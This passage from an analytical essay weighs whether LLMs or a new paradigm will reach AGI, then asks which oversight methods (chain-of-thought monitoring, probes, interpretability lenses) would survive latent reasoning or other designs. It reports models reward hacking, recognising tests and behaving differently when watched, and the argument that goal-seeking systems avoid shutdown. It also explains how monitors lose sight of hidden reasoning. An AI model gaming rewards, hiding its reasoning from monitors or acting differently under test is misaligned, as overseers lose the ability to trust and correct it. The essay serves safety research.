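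Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time will be right five times in a row with probability 0.97⁵, or about 86%, if its errors are independent. The same arithmetic explains why small error rates matter at work. If a job has 20 steps, each with a 97% chance of success, and the model never corrects its mistakes, it will finish the job correctly only 54% of the time. At 99.5% per step, the figure is 90%. Models often do correct their mistakes, so real jobs can go better than this. Astra's low score on AutomationBench suggests that models still often get office work wrong.

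Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models were likely to get wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than those on ordinary easy questions. Their analysis of the errors is more informative, and it found that mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. A model can't reason its way to the right answer if it has misread the picture. This gives some support to LeCun's view that current AI handles images badly, but it doesn't show whether the solution is a world model or just better training on images.

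### What experts think is missing

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel report on the future of AI research, which included a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. About 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about scaling, so a respondent who expected deep learning to reach AGI after one or two important inventions could have given the same answer.

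Before leaving Meta that same year, LeCun said that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that AI was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In an interview that Transformer quoted in mid-2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation". He put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at about 50%.

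All of these opinions predate the proofs of October 2026, and the AAAI survey also predates most of the progress in reasoning models. People who doubted LLMs because they thought the models could not do original mathematics now have much more reason to change their minds than those who were worried about continual learning. The AAAI figure does not separate the two groups, so we can't tell how far it would fall if the association repeated the survey today.

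*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), a more recent essay from Google DeepMind, lists paradigm shifts as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with scaling, better coordination between AI agents, and AI that improves itself. This suggests another possibility, that the current paradigm reaches AGI and a different one then takes over.

Most of these experts also have money or reputations at stake, so their arguments are better evidence than their confidence. LeCun, Silver, Sutton and Cao run companies whose success depends on LLMs falling short in some way, while Hassabis leads one that sells LLMs.

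### What performance can tell us

The abilities of LLMs are much better evidence for the sufficiency claim than the lack of a rival is. As LLMs master more of the tasks that make up general intelligence, the claim depends less on ruling out alternatives, so Stanford's objection applies to it less. This progress supports the first-arrival claim less, because a rival could still overtake LLMs on the remaining tasks.

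But closing one gap leaves the others open. Suppose someone sees four possible obstacles (learning from little experience, continual learning, novelty and reliability) and gives LLMs an independent 0.8 chance of overcoming each. The chance of overcoming all four is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. If the proofs of October 2026 completely removed the worry about novelty, the chance would rise to 0.8³, or 0.51. The obstacles are probably related, so overcoming one should make us somewhat more optimistic about the rest. The calculation also leaves out any obstacle that nobody has thought of.

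Present failures are just as hard to interpret. A low score on a test of continual learning could reflect a permanent limit of LLMs, or only that developers have recently started to work on the problem. Marcus's example of the gloves was a real weakness in 2022, but no one could tell from the scores of that year's models whether it would last. We would learn more from Byrnes's linear algebra experiment than from another famous proof, because it would test whether a model can build on a whole subject that was missing from its training. Someone would have to pay for a large training run on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, and give the model enough time to learn.

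## Estimating the chance and the date of a change of paradigm

To estimate how likely LLMs are to reach AGI first, we have to divide 100% among LLMs, the proposed rivals, and everything else. Philosophers of science call "everything else" the catch-all hypothesis, which holds only that the right answer is not on the list. Anyone who takes Stanford's argument seriously has to give it some probability, but it is hard to reason about because nobody can say what it predicts.

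### The catch-all hypothesis

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after we learn some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

P(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over every hypothesis, including the catch-all. Suppose E is the proof of the local smoothing conjecture by OpenAI's models. To calculate P(E), we would need to know how likely such a proof was if the first AGI is going to be a system that nobody has thought of. We have no good way to estimate this, because that system could be closely related to LLMs or have nothing in common with them.

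Statisticians have disagreed about how serious this problem is. In a discussion reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), George Barnard insisted that hypotheses must be defined well enough to yield probabilities for the data. Dennis Lindley called this a red herring, replying that such a probability only compares the hypotheses people have suggested, "conditionally on the fact that there is nothing new", and that if somebody suggests a brilliant new one tomorrow, we bring it in. Lindley's answer works for comparing known hypotheses, but not for estimating how likely it is that somebody will suggest a new one.

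According to Wesley Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), the philosopher Abner Shimony thought that experience gives some guidance in setting a hypothesis's initial probability. He argued that serious scientists' hypotheses sometimes succeed, so none should start with a probability near zero. But science is also difficult and frustrating, so each should start fairly low, which leaves a fairly high probability for the catch-all, the possibility that none of the proposed hypotheses is true.

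Salmon wanted to avoid having to say what the catch-all predicts. This is possible if we only compare two stated hypotheses:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁)] / [P(H₂) × P(E | H₂)].

P(E) has canceled out, and the catch-all with it. But the ratio alone can mislead. Suppose someone thinks LLMs are nine times as likely to reach AGI first as all the named rivals together. LLMs then have a 90% chance only if the catch-all has no chance. If the catch-all has a 30% chance, LLMs have 63%.

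Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, keep the catch-all but leave its probability unspecified, an approach they call open-minded Bayesianism. In their main example, a food inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. The chance of this is one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and about one in 3,000 if it is careless, so the result favors carelessness by more than three million to one. But the result is very unlikely either way, so she thinks of another explanation, that her test strips are contaminated. Contamination would make five positives certain, and therefore 3,125 times as likely as they are if the kitchen is careless.

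In Wenmackers and Romeijn's method, a new hypothesis takes its probability from the catch-all hypothesis, and the ratios between the old hypotheses stay the same. They accept the drawback that the inspector's probabilities apply only on the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses she is considering.

The example also suggests that a result which every hypothesis on the list made very unlikely would be a warning that the list is incomplete. The steady improvement of LLMs is not such a warning, because supporters of scaling predicted it. But the absence of a warning doesn't tell us the probability of the catch-all, and anyone deciding how much to prepare for an unknown kind of AI needs at least a rough estimate of it. Salmon suggests treating initial probabilities as estimates of how often hypotheses of a given kind succeed. For AI, this means asking how long paradigms tend to last.

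### Estimating from a paradigm's age

Scott Alexander (2026) makes such an estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a reply to people who think that LLMs can never become AGI and conclude that AGI is too far away to worry about. He argues that even if AGI requires a new paradigm, that paradigm may come soon.

He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The reasoning behind it is that we are probably not seeing a paradigm at any special point in its life. There is then a one-in-four chance that it is in the last quarter of its life. If it is nine years old, being in the last quarter means that it has at most three years left. In general, if a paradigm is a years old, the chance of a successor within t years is

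t / (a + t).

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally revolutionary successor is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes it 16 years old, so the chance of a successor is 25% within a little over five years and 50% within 16.

These results depend heavily on what we count as the paradigm and when we think it began.

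| Paradigm and starting date | Age in 2026 | Successor within 3 years | Successor within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 60% | 83% |
| Transformers, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 53% |
| Deep learning, from the ImageNet result in 2012 | 14 | 18% | 42% |
| Deep learning, from 2010 | 16 | 16% | 38% |
| Networks trained with backpropagation, from 1986 | 40 | 7% | 20% |
| Neural networks, from the perceptron in 1958 | 68 | 4% | 13% |

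Moving the start of deep learning by two years changes the estimate little, but moving from one level to another changes it a great deal. If one person gives "a new paradigm" a 60% chance of arriving by 2029 and another gives it 4%, both may be using the formula correctly at different levels.

The rule is also unreliable for young paradigms. In 2018, when the transformer was a year old, it would have given an 89% chance of a successor by 2026, but nothing has clearly displaced the transformer. Such errors are unavoidable, because the rule is only right on average over a paradigm's whole life. It predicts a successor too soon at the beginning and too late at the end. We also aren't looking at LLMs at a random moment. People are asking about their successor in 2026 because LLMs have become so successful, and it isn't obvious whether that places us early or late in their life.

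### Counting research instead of years

A paradigm ends only when somebody finds a better one, so it may make more sense to measure its age in research than in years. If researchers have done an amount A of research since the paradigm began and will do a further amount R, the chance that they find a successor becomes R / (A + R). If they do as much research in the next three years as in the last nine, the chance of a successor to the transformer within three years is 50%, instead of the 25% given by counting years.

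This does not require an extraordinary acceleration. If a field's annual research doubles every three years, the next three years will contain slightly more research than the last nine, and the formula gives 53%.

But new ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Alexander thinks that in most fields this roughly cancels out the growth in the number of researchers, so major advances come at fairly constant intervals. If he is right, counting calendar years already allows for ordinary growth, and only unusually fast growth should shorten the estimate. He thinks AI research is growing unusually fast and will speed up further when AI systems contribute to it. He therefore treats the estimates from Lindy's Law as an upper bound on how long a new paradigm will take.

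*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a study of Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

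The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

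The result surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

If the search for new paradigms also went twice as fast as its average over the last nine years, the chance of a successor to the transformer within three years would be 6/15, or 40%. If it went 1.4 times as fast, the chance would be 32%.

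The increase in research labor may be much larger than the increase in progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a model's abilities depend on both its algorithms and its training computation. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve by more than twice the old rate for overall progress to double. She uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. If labor and computation are equally important, progress on algorithms is proportional to

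√(labor × computation),

so with the same computation, doubling it takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic employees informally reported a figure of about 12.

Ten times the labor in the formula would give a 77% chance of a successor within three years, but this is too high because, as Cotra notes, experiments also need computation. It is also unclear how far these figures apply to finding a new paradigm. METR measured how fast a company was improving models of a familiar kind on tasks with clear answers. Looking for a different learning algorithm is much less well defined, and an AI that is excellent at improving LLMs may be little help with it. In that case, AI assistance would bring AGI closer mainly by speeding up the current paradigm, which would make the first-arrival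 claim more likely for LLMs. If AI helped equally with both kinds of research, both would speed up, but the current paradigm would gain no advantage.

### Allowing for how hard the problem is

Before Alexander, Tom Davidson had used a similar method to estimate when AGI itself would arrive. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, began with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year of research as a trial that may succeed or fail. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next trial will succeed. The chance of at least one success in the next t trials is then

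t / (n + 1 + t),

which is nearly the same as Alexander's formula. Davidson counted 64 years of failure from 1956, when the field of AI began, to 2020. That gives a 20% chance of AGI in the following 16 years.

Davidson rejected this figure because the rule starts out far too optimistic. It would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, although ambitious projects hardly ever succeed so quickly. He therefore replaced the 50% with a lower number, which he chose by looking at how long comparable scientific and technical projects had taken. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, the formula becomes

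t / (n + N − 1 + t).

With N = 300, his central value, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to about 4%. The chance is higher if each trial is a given percentage increase in total research or in the computation used for the largest systems, because both were growing quickly. His central estimates were 8% for research and 15% for computation. After combining several versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

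Davidson's forecast of AGI is badly out of date because he deliberately left out any evidence about how close AI was to the goal, and the models of 2026 supply a lot of it. Almost no such evidence exists for a paradigm that nobody has conceived, so his method suits the catch-all better than it suits AGI.

His correction also solves Alexander's problem with young paradigms. In Davidson's formula, N − 1 is the number of years within which we would initially have expected a 50% chance of success. For a paradigm, this is how long we would have expected it to last when it was new. The table shows the formula applied to the transformer, which has gone nine years without a successor.

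| Expected life when new | Successor within 3 years | Successor within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance (Alexander's rule) | 25% | 53% |
| 5 years, about the time from the ImageNet result to the transformer | 18% | 42% |
| 25 years, about as long as symbolic AI led the field | 8% | 23% |

AI has had too few changes of paradigm for us to choose between these rows with any confidence. Five years is a reasonable guess for a change as large as the one from recurrent networks to transformers. A change as large as the one from symbolic AI to neural networks is probably further away. In both cases, the chance of a change within ten years is too high to ignore but well below certainty.

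### Adding up the routes to AGI

The chance of a new paradigm is only part of what we want to know, because LLMs may reach AGI without one. The following numbers are an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose LLMs have a 60% chance of reaching AGI within ten years, a number on which experts disagree widely. Suppose also that a successor to the transformer arrives according to Alexander's formula, independently of how LLMs do, and that it is sufficient for AGI as soon as somebody invents it. The chance of a successor within ten years is 10/19, or about 53%. AGI then fails to arrive only if both routes fail:

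P(AGI within ten years) = 1 − 0.4 × 9/19 ≈ 0.81.

LLMs fail and the successor succeeds in about 21% of all cases (0.4 × 10/19), which is about 26% of the cases in which AGI arrives.

That 26% leaves out cases in which LLMs would have reached AGI but the successor does so sooner. To include them, we assume that if LLMs reach AGI within the ten years, every date in that period is equally likely. A new paradigm then gets there first in about half of the cases in which AGI arrives. The next table shows how the results change when we vary one or two assumptions. Its last two columns are shares of the cases in which AGI arrives within ten years.

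| Assumptions | AGI within 10 years | Only a new paradigm succeeds | A new paradigm is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 81% | 26% | 50% |
| LLMs have a 90% chance | 95% | 6% | 36% |
| LLMs have a 30% chance | 67% | 55% | 70% |
| The successor needs 5 years of development | 74% | 19% | 27% |
| The successor has a 1 in 3 chance of being sufficient | 67% | 10% | 20% |
| It needs 5 years and has a 1 in 3 chance | 65% | 7% | 11% |

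The estimated chance that AGI will require a new paradigm depends mostly on the probability we assign to LLMs reaching AGI. The estimated chance that a new paradigm will reach AGI first depends most on the assumption that the new paradigm will be sufficient for AGI as soon as it appears. Without that assumption, the estimate falls from 50% to 11%. The assumption is not very plausible, because even a revolutionary improvement can fall well short of AGI at first. The transformer was such an improvement in 2017, and that year's translation systems were clearly not AGI.

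Alexander gives a reason to expect a short delay. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centers now exist. A company willing to bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain. This is plausible for a method that runs well on today's chips, but less so for one that suits them as badly as neural networks suited the processors of the 1980s.

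Alexander also doubts that the two routes are independent. As long as LLMs keep improving with scale, he expects the leading companies to avoid the risk of pursuing something new. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, and then progress at the old rate. A successor would then be more likely in the cases where LLMs fail. If its chance in those cases were 70% instead of 53%, the total chance of AGI within ten years would rise from 81% to 88%.

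A few months seems optimistic, given that researchers had the idea of a multilayer network for decades before they could use it well. LLMs might also fail because AGI is a very hard problem, in which case the successor would probably fail too. If the successor had a 30% chance of success in those cases, the total chance would be 72%.

### How quickly would a new paradigm reach AGI?

Steven Byrnes and Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in 2025 about how long a brain-like learning algorithm would take to go from first seeming relevant to AGI to reaching superintelligence. Byrnes expects this to take at most about two years. He thinks it could take no time at all, because a single training run might pass both points. He also expects the training to need very little computation, perhaps a single gaming graphics card.

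His main reason, besides his belief that intelligence has a simple core, is that LLMs and brains learn differently. LLMs become useful early because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go. By the time it could do intellectual work that LLMs can't, it would already have nearly all the parts it needed, and more training would make it more capable than people. His view implies that such a system would arrive abruptly, but not necessarily soon.

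Greenblatt replied that a weaker version would come first, and that developers could combine it with LLMs or train it partly on human data. He also expects a new method to need a very large amount of computation at first and to become efficient later. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automated big parts of AI research. He also doesn't think a simple core would make development quick. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern LLMs work, but getting them to their present level took many years of research.

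Both appeal to games. In one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to somewhat above the best in about 25 hours. Greenblatt warns that comparing points within a single run can exaggerate the speed of progress. He estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. If training runs kept growing fourfold a year, that increase would take between two and a half and four years. A method that began on small computers could get the same increase much faster if it were run in existing data centers.

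Byrnes doubts that mixing in imitation would help. Someone who hears a remark she doesn't understand will ask what it means, and he thinks a reflex to repeat it in similar situations would only get in the way of her learning. Another participant in the discussion argued that evolution built the brain through many small changes, each useful, so partial copies of the brain's algorithm should be useful too. The reply was that engineers may not copy the parts in the order they evolved. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

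Greenblatt estimated a 10% chance or so that, before AI could fully automate AI research, some discovery would produce a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress. He also gave LLMs about a 65% chance of being the key paradigm if AGI, which he defined as AI that could fully automate AI research, arrived before 2035. That leaves about 35% for everything else, which is within the range of the last column in the illustration.

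The record of AI so far favors Greenblatt's view that new methods develop gradually, since researchers added attention to recurrent networks three years before the transformer, which uses attention without recurrence. But Byrnes points out that a new paradigm will struggle to attract interest or money until it can do things that LLMs cannot, and LLMs can do more every year. A rival that matched GPT-3 would have been a sensation in 2020, but hardly anyone would notice it in 2026. By the time a rival did something that LLMs could not, it might already be close to general intelligence, so there could be less warning even if it had developed gradually.

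## Which alignment methods would still work under a different paradigm

If a new paradigm arrived with little warning, developers would at first have to rely on alignment methods designed for LLMs. For *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts and examined how well today's methods of detecting misbehavior would work as AI changes. They concluded that these methods depend on features that AI systems merely happen to have today, and that many of those features will probably weaken or disappear. They identified more than twenty ways this could happen.

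The table sorts the main alignment methods by what they need from the system. The last three columns show whether each method would still work for a different kind of AI. "Yes" means the method would work about as well as it does for today's LLMs, which is not always very well.

| What the method needs | Examples | LLM that reasons in hidden states | Deep network that learns without human text | Learner that is not a neural network |
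|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written in language | Reading the model's chain of thought | Mostly no | No | Only if it reasons in language |
| Training on human text | Examples of good behavior, written constitutions | Yes | No | Only if it learns from human text |
| A network trained by gradient descent | Current interpretability tools | Yes, with changes | Partly | No |
| A system that learns | Debate, help from other AI systems, behavioral tests | Yes | Tests yes, debate once it has language | Tests yes, debate once it has language |
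| Nothing about the design | Security, law, theory of agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developers usually make an LLM helpful and honest by training it on examples of good answers. Alternatively, they write a constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave, and reward the model for following it. Both approaches depend on pretraining. A model pretrained on millions of conversations already has a rough idea of what "honest" means, so further training only has to bring out behavior it can already imitate. The constitution would be meaningless to a network that had learned everything by trial and error in a simulation. Developers could teach it language afterward, but understanding a description of good behavior would not by itself give it a reason to behave that way.

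Debate assumes much less about how AI systems are trained. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a human judge decides which one won, in the hope that exposing a flaw in an argument is easier than hiding it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 and compared it to the self-play used to train Go programs, so the idea does not depend on pretraining. But the systems must be able to argue in a language the judge understands.

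Behavioral tests seem to need even less, because a tester can put any system in a situation and see what it does. But the result is useful only if the system behaves the same way outside the test, and UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that frontier models increasingly recognize tests and adjust their behavior. Tests may also go out of date faster under a different paradigm. An LLM's weights stay fixed after release, so an earlier test still describes the same model. Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems may keep updating their weights between sessions, as Sutton's and Byrnes's designs would, and such a system could pass every test and behave quite differently a few months later.

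Security, law and the theory of agents don't depend on a particular AI design. Protecting a system's files from theft is equally useful whatever the files contain. A standard argument in the theory of agents is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not reach the goal afterward. This applies to both LLMs and brain-like AI if they pursue goals. But developers can't use the argument to find out which goal a particular system has or how to change it, and methods that assume more about the system can sometimes do both.

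Particular laws can also assume a paradigm, though law in general does not. The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train brain-like AI. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, that card would need about 3,000 years to reach the Act's threshold. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, so the law, too, may depend on people being able to inspect the system.

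### Why reading a model's reasoning works

Before answering a hard question, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. A monitor, usually another AI system, can read this text for signs of misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and institutes, calls this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Such monitoring has already been useful, because models often write something like "Let's hack" before they exploit a flaw in a task.

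The method works partly because of how a transformer is built. Information about a token moves up through the layers and can pass to later tokens on the way, but it can never move back down to a lower layer. To work further on a result from the top layer, the model has to write a token, which then enters again at the bottom. If a model has L layers and each can perform one step of a calculation, writing n tokens allows roughly

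n × L

successive steps. A model with 100 layers would therefore need to write at least 100 tokens or so to complete a calculation with 10,000 successive steps.

This arithmetic shows that some of the reasoning must pass through the text, but not that people can understand it. The model could in principle use words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they learned from human text to use words roughly as people do. The method therefore also depends on pretraining on human text.

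For easier tasks, a model may tend to write down its reasoning without needing to. Korbak and colleagues expect monitoring to be less reliable then, since training or circumstances could change that tendency. They also point out that some harmful actions may need little reasoning, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

### How it could stop working

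If a developer runs the same 100 layers four times for each token, the calculation with 10,000 steps needs only about 25 written tokens. If the model can send the numbers from its top layer straight back to the bottom without turning them into a word, it may not need to write anything. This is called latent reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues list it as one of four threats to the method.

The other three come from training and could arise without a change in architecture. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the model's reasoning readable. If developers reward chains of thought for looking good, the model may learn to write ones that no longer reflect how it reaches its answers. Rewarding good-looking final answers could have a similar effect, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer.

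In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with "recurrent depth", meaning that it runs some layers repeatedly. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. By the arithmetic above, doubling the depth halves the number of tokens a model has to write, so very long reasoning would still have to appear in the text.

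But what a model can do without writing depends on more than depth. AISI gave models mathematical problems and did not let them write any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had solved only problems that would take about 6. These times measure difficulty rather than the number of successive steps, so they don't contradict Pachocki. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

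OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some changes of architecture improve models' unwritten reasoning, as does a lower error at predicting text during pretraining. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor by reading their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with prediction error. Scaling lowers prediction error, so reading the chain of thought could become much less useful even if LLMs never have a successor.

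### What remains when a model reasons in hidden states

Monitoring may still be possible when a model's reasoning is hidden. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) asked models each question twice, once with a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020" and once without. They counted a model as relying on the hint if the hint changed its answer to the suggested one. Monitors then saw only the version with the hint and had to judge whether the model had relied on the hint.

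The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small program trained to detect from the model's internal activity when it was relying on the hint. The probe worked well whether the model reasoned in words or in hidden states. Reading the written reasoning worked about as well in arithmetic, where the steps often didn't lead to the model's answer. Translating hidden reasoning into text and training a monitor on the translations closed the gap for arithmetic but not for common-sense questions.

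The models had only about a billion parameters, and relying on a hint is a simple kind of misbehavior. The probe also needed labeled examples of that misbehavior and access to the models' internal activity. Developers have this access, but customers and outside researchers usually don't.

Translations of hidden reasoning can also be misleading. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, studied small models that earlier researchers had interpreted as comparing several routes through a puzzle, or as storing the intermediate results of a sum. They found similar patterns in control models that lacked the mechanism supposed to produce them. They then removed the hidden thoughts from one of the models, Coconut. Its accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.8% on the route puzzles, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. The hidden thoughts were needed for arithmetic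 but not for the route puzzles, and an observer could not have learned this just by reading them.

Developers may be able to preserve readable reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that made models' behavior easier to predict from their chains of thought, even in models where this had become difficult. It is unclear how well the improvement would survive further training. The objective also does little for a model that doesn't need to write anything informative. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) states that leading AI systems "have to keep looking like LLMs" for this kind of safety argument to work. As a fallback, it proposes using another model to translate the reasoning into text, but the experiments on Coconut show why someone would have to check the translations carefully.

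### Do interpretability tools carry over?

Interpretability researchers try to understand a network from its internal activity instead of from what it writes. One recent tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a model is ready to use at a given layer. Let h be the list of numbers that represents a token at that layer, and let h_top be the corresponding list at the top. The lens calculates

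J = average of ∂h_top / ∂h

over many passages. J shows how small changes in h typically affect the top layer. Multiplying h by J gives an estimate of what h will contribute there, and the model's own output step turns the result into a ranking of words. For a question about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the lens can reveal "Italy", which appears neither in the question nor in the answer.

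Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tried the lens on Ouro, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times. A lens fitted to the end of the last loop showed only punctuation during the first three. Separate lenses fitted to the end of each loop showed meaningful concepts from the second loop onward. Ouro's training makes the state at the end of every loop readable as a word, so each loop converts its results into that form and the next loop converts them back. The lens cannot track a concept through that conversion. In Huginn, which repeats a block of four layers, the lens could track concepts through only about two of the 16 repetitions.

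The failure on Ouro was particularly worrying because it produced no error message. Someone who applied the standard tool without knowing about the problem could easily have concluded that nothing interesting was happening in the first three loops.

In a second paper, *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), Wang and Reid studied Mamba, a state-space model. Besides the usual layer outputs for each token, Mamba has a running memory, which the original lens does not cover. They fitted a second lens to this memory and tested both lenses on prompts with a known intermediate concept. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how high that concept ranked among the lens's top 100 words. The last column is a control in which they scrambled the memory's coordinates.

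| Task for Mamba-2 | Layer outputs only | Memory only | Both | Both, with memory scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an intermediate step | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Order of operations in arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

The tool also worked on Mamba-2, but only after someone realized that it had to read the layers' memory as well as their output. One prompt asked what lies across the northern border of the state where the Space Needle stands. While Mamba-2 processed the words "its northern border", Seattle dropped out of the 100 top-ranked words in every layer's output, but it stayed in first place in one layer's memory. The original lens alone would have suggested that the model no longer held any information about the city.

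Changing what the lens found was much less successful. If a model is working out which language people speak in Brazil, replacing "Brazil" with "Mexico" inside it should change the answer to Spanish. Such edits produced the requested answer in only 5 to 15 of 90 trials, depending on the model. Pythia, an ordinary transformer about the same size as Mamba-2, scored lowest, but it had answered only 19 of the 90 questions correctly before any edit. In the earlier study, a slightly different edit succeeded in 47 of 90 trials on a transformer ten times as large. The weak results may therefore be due more to the models' small size and the editing method than to Mamba's design.

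A more optimistic result is less convincing than it sounds. Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into thousands of features that ideally stand for one concept each. They reported that 99.98% of the features in a small Mamba model aligned with a feature in a small transformer. Their measure of similarity was

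J = (tokens on which both features are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active).

They called two features aligned if J was above 0.35, a cutoff based on the observed range of 0.23 to 0.41. Even the best-matched pair was therefore active together on only 41% of the tokens where either feature was active. They also chose each match from 32,768 candidates without measuring how similar the best match would be by chance. This experiment doesn't establish that the two models share most of their concepts, though they may well do so.

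Researchers are also extending these tools to other designs. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to diffusion language models, which refine many tokens in parallel instead of writing them one after another. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that descriptions of circuits in transformers do not transfer directly to convolutional networks, even though researchers first developed circuit analysis on those networks.

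Nearly all of these tests used language models trained by gradient descent. The Jacobian lens needs a vocabulary, which neither AlphaZero nor a JEPA world model has. Probes are simpler and can work without one. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and his colleagues used them to detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. But they had to know which concepts to look for, because a probe cannot find a concept that nobody has labeled. A system that learns without human text is more likely to have such concepts. If the learner were not a neural network, researchers would have to develop tools from scratch.

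### Would other paradigms be more dangerous?

Adam Marblestone told Transformer that we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercializing LLMs first. LLMs are trained on human writing, which contains cruelty and deceit but on average reflects fairly ordinary values. He said this puts them "fairly close to something you can tweak" into being honest and harmless. He thinks AI based on neuroscience might be "pretty dangerous".

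An agent that learns only from rewards has no such starting point. In OpenAI's early days, researchers trained agents to race boats in a video game that gave points for hitting targets along the way. The agents learned to drive in circles, which earned more points than finishing the race. A person who had never played would have known from the word "race" what the designers wanted.

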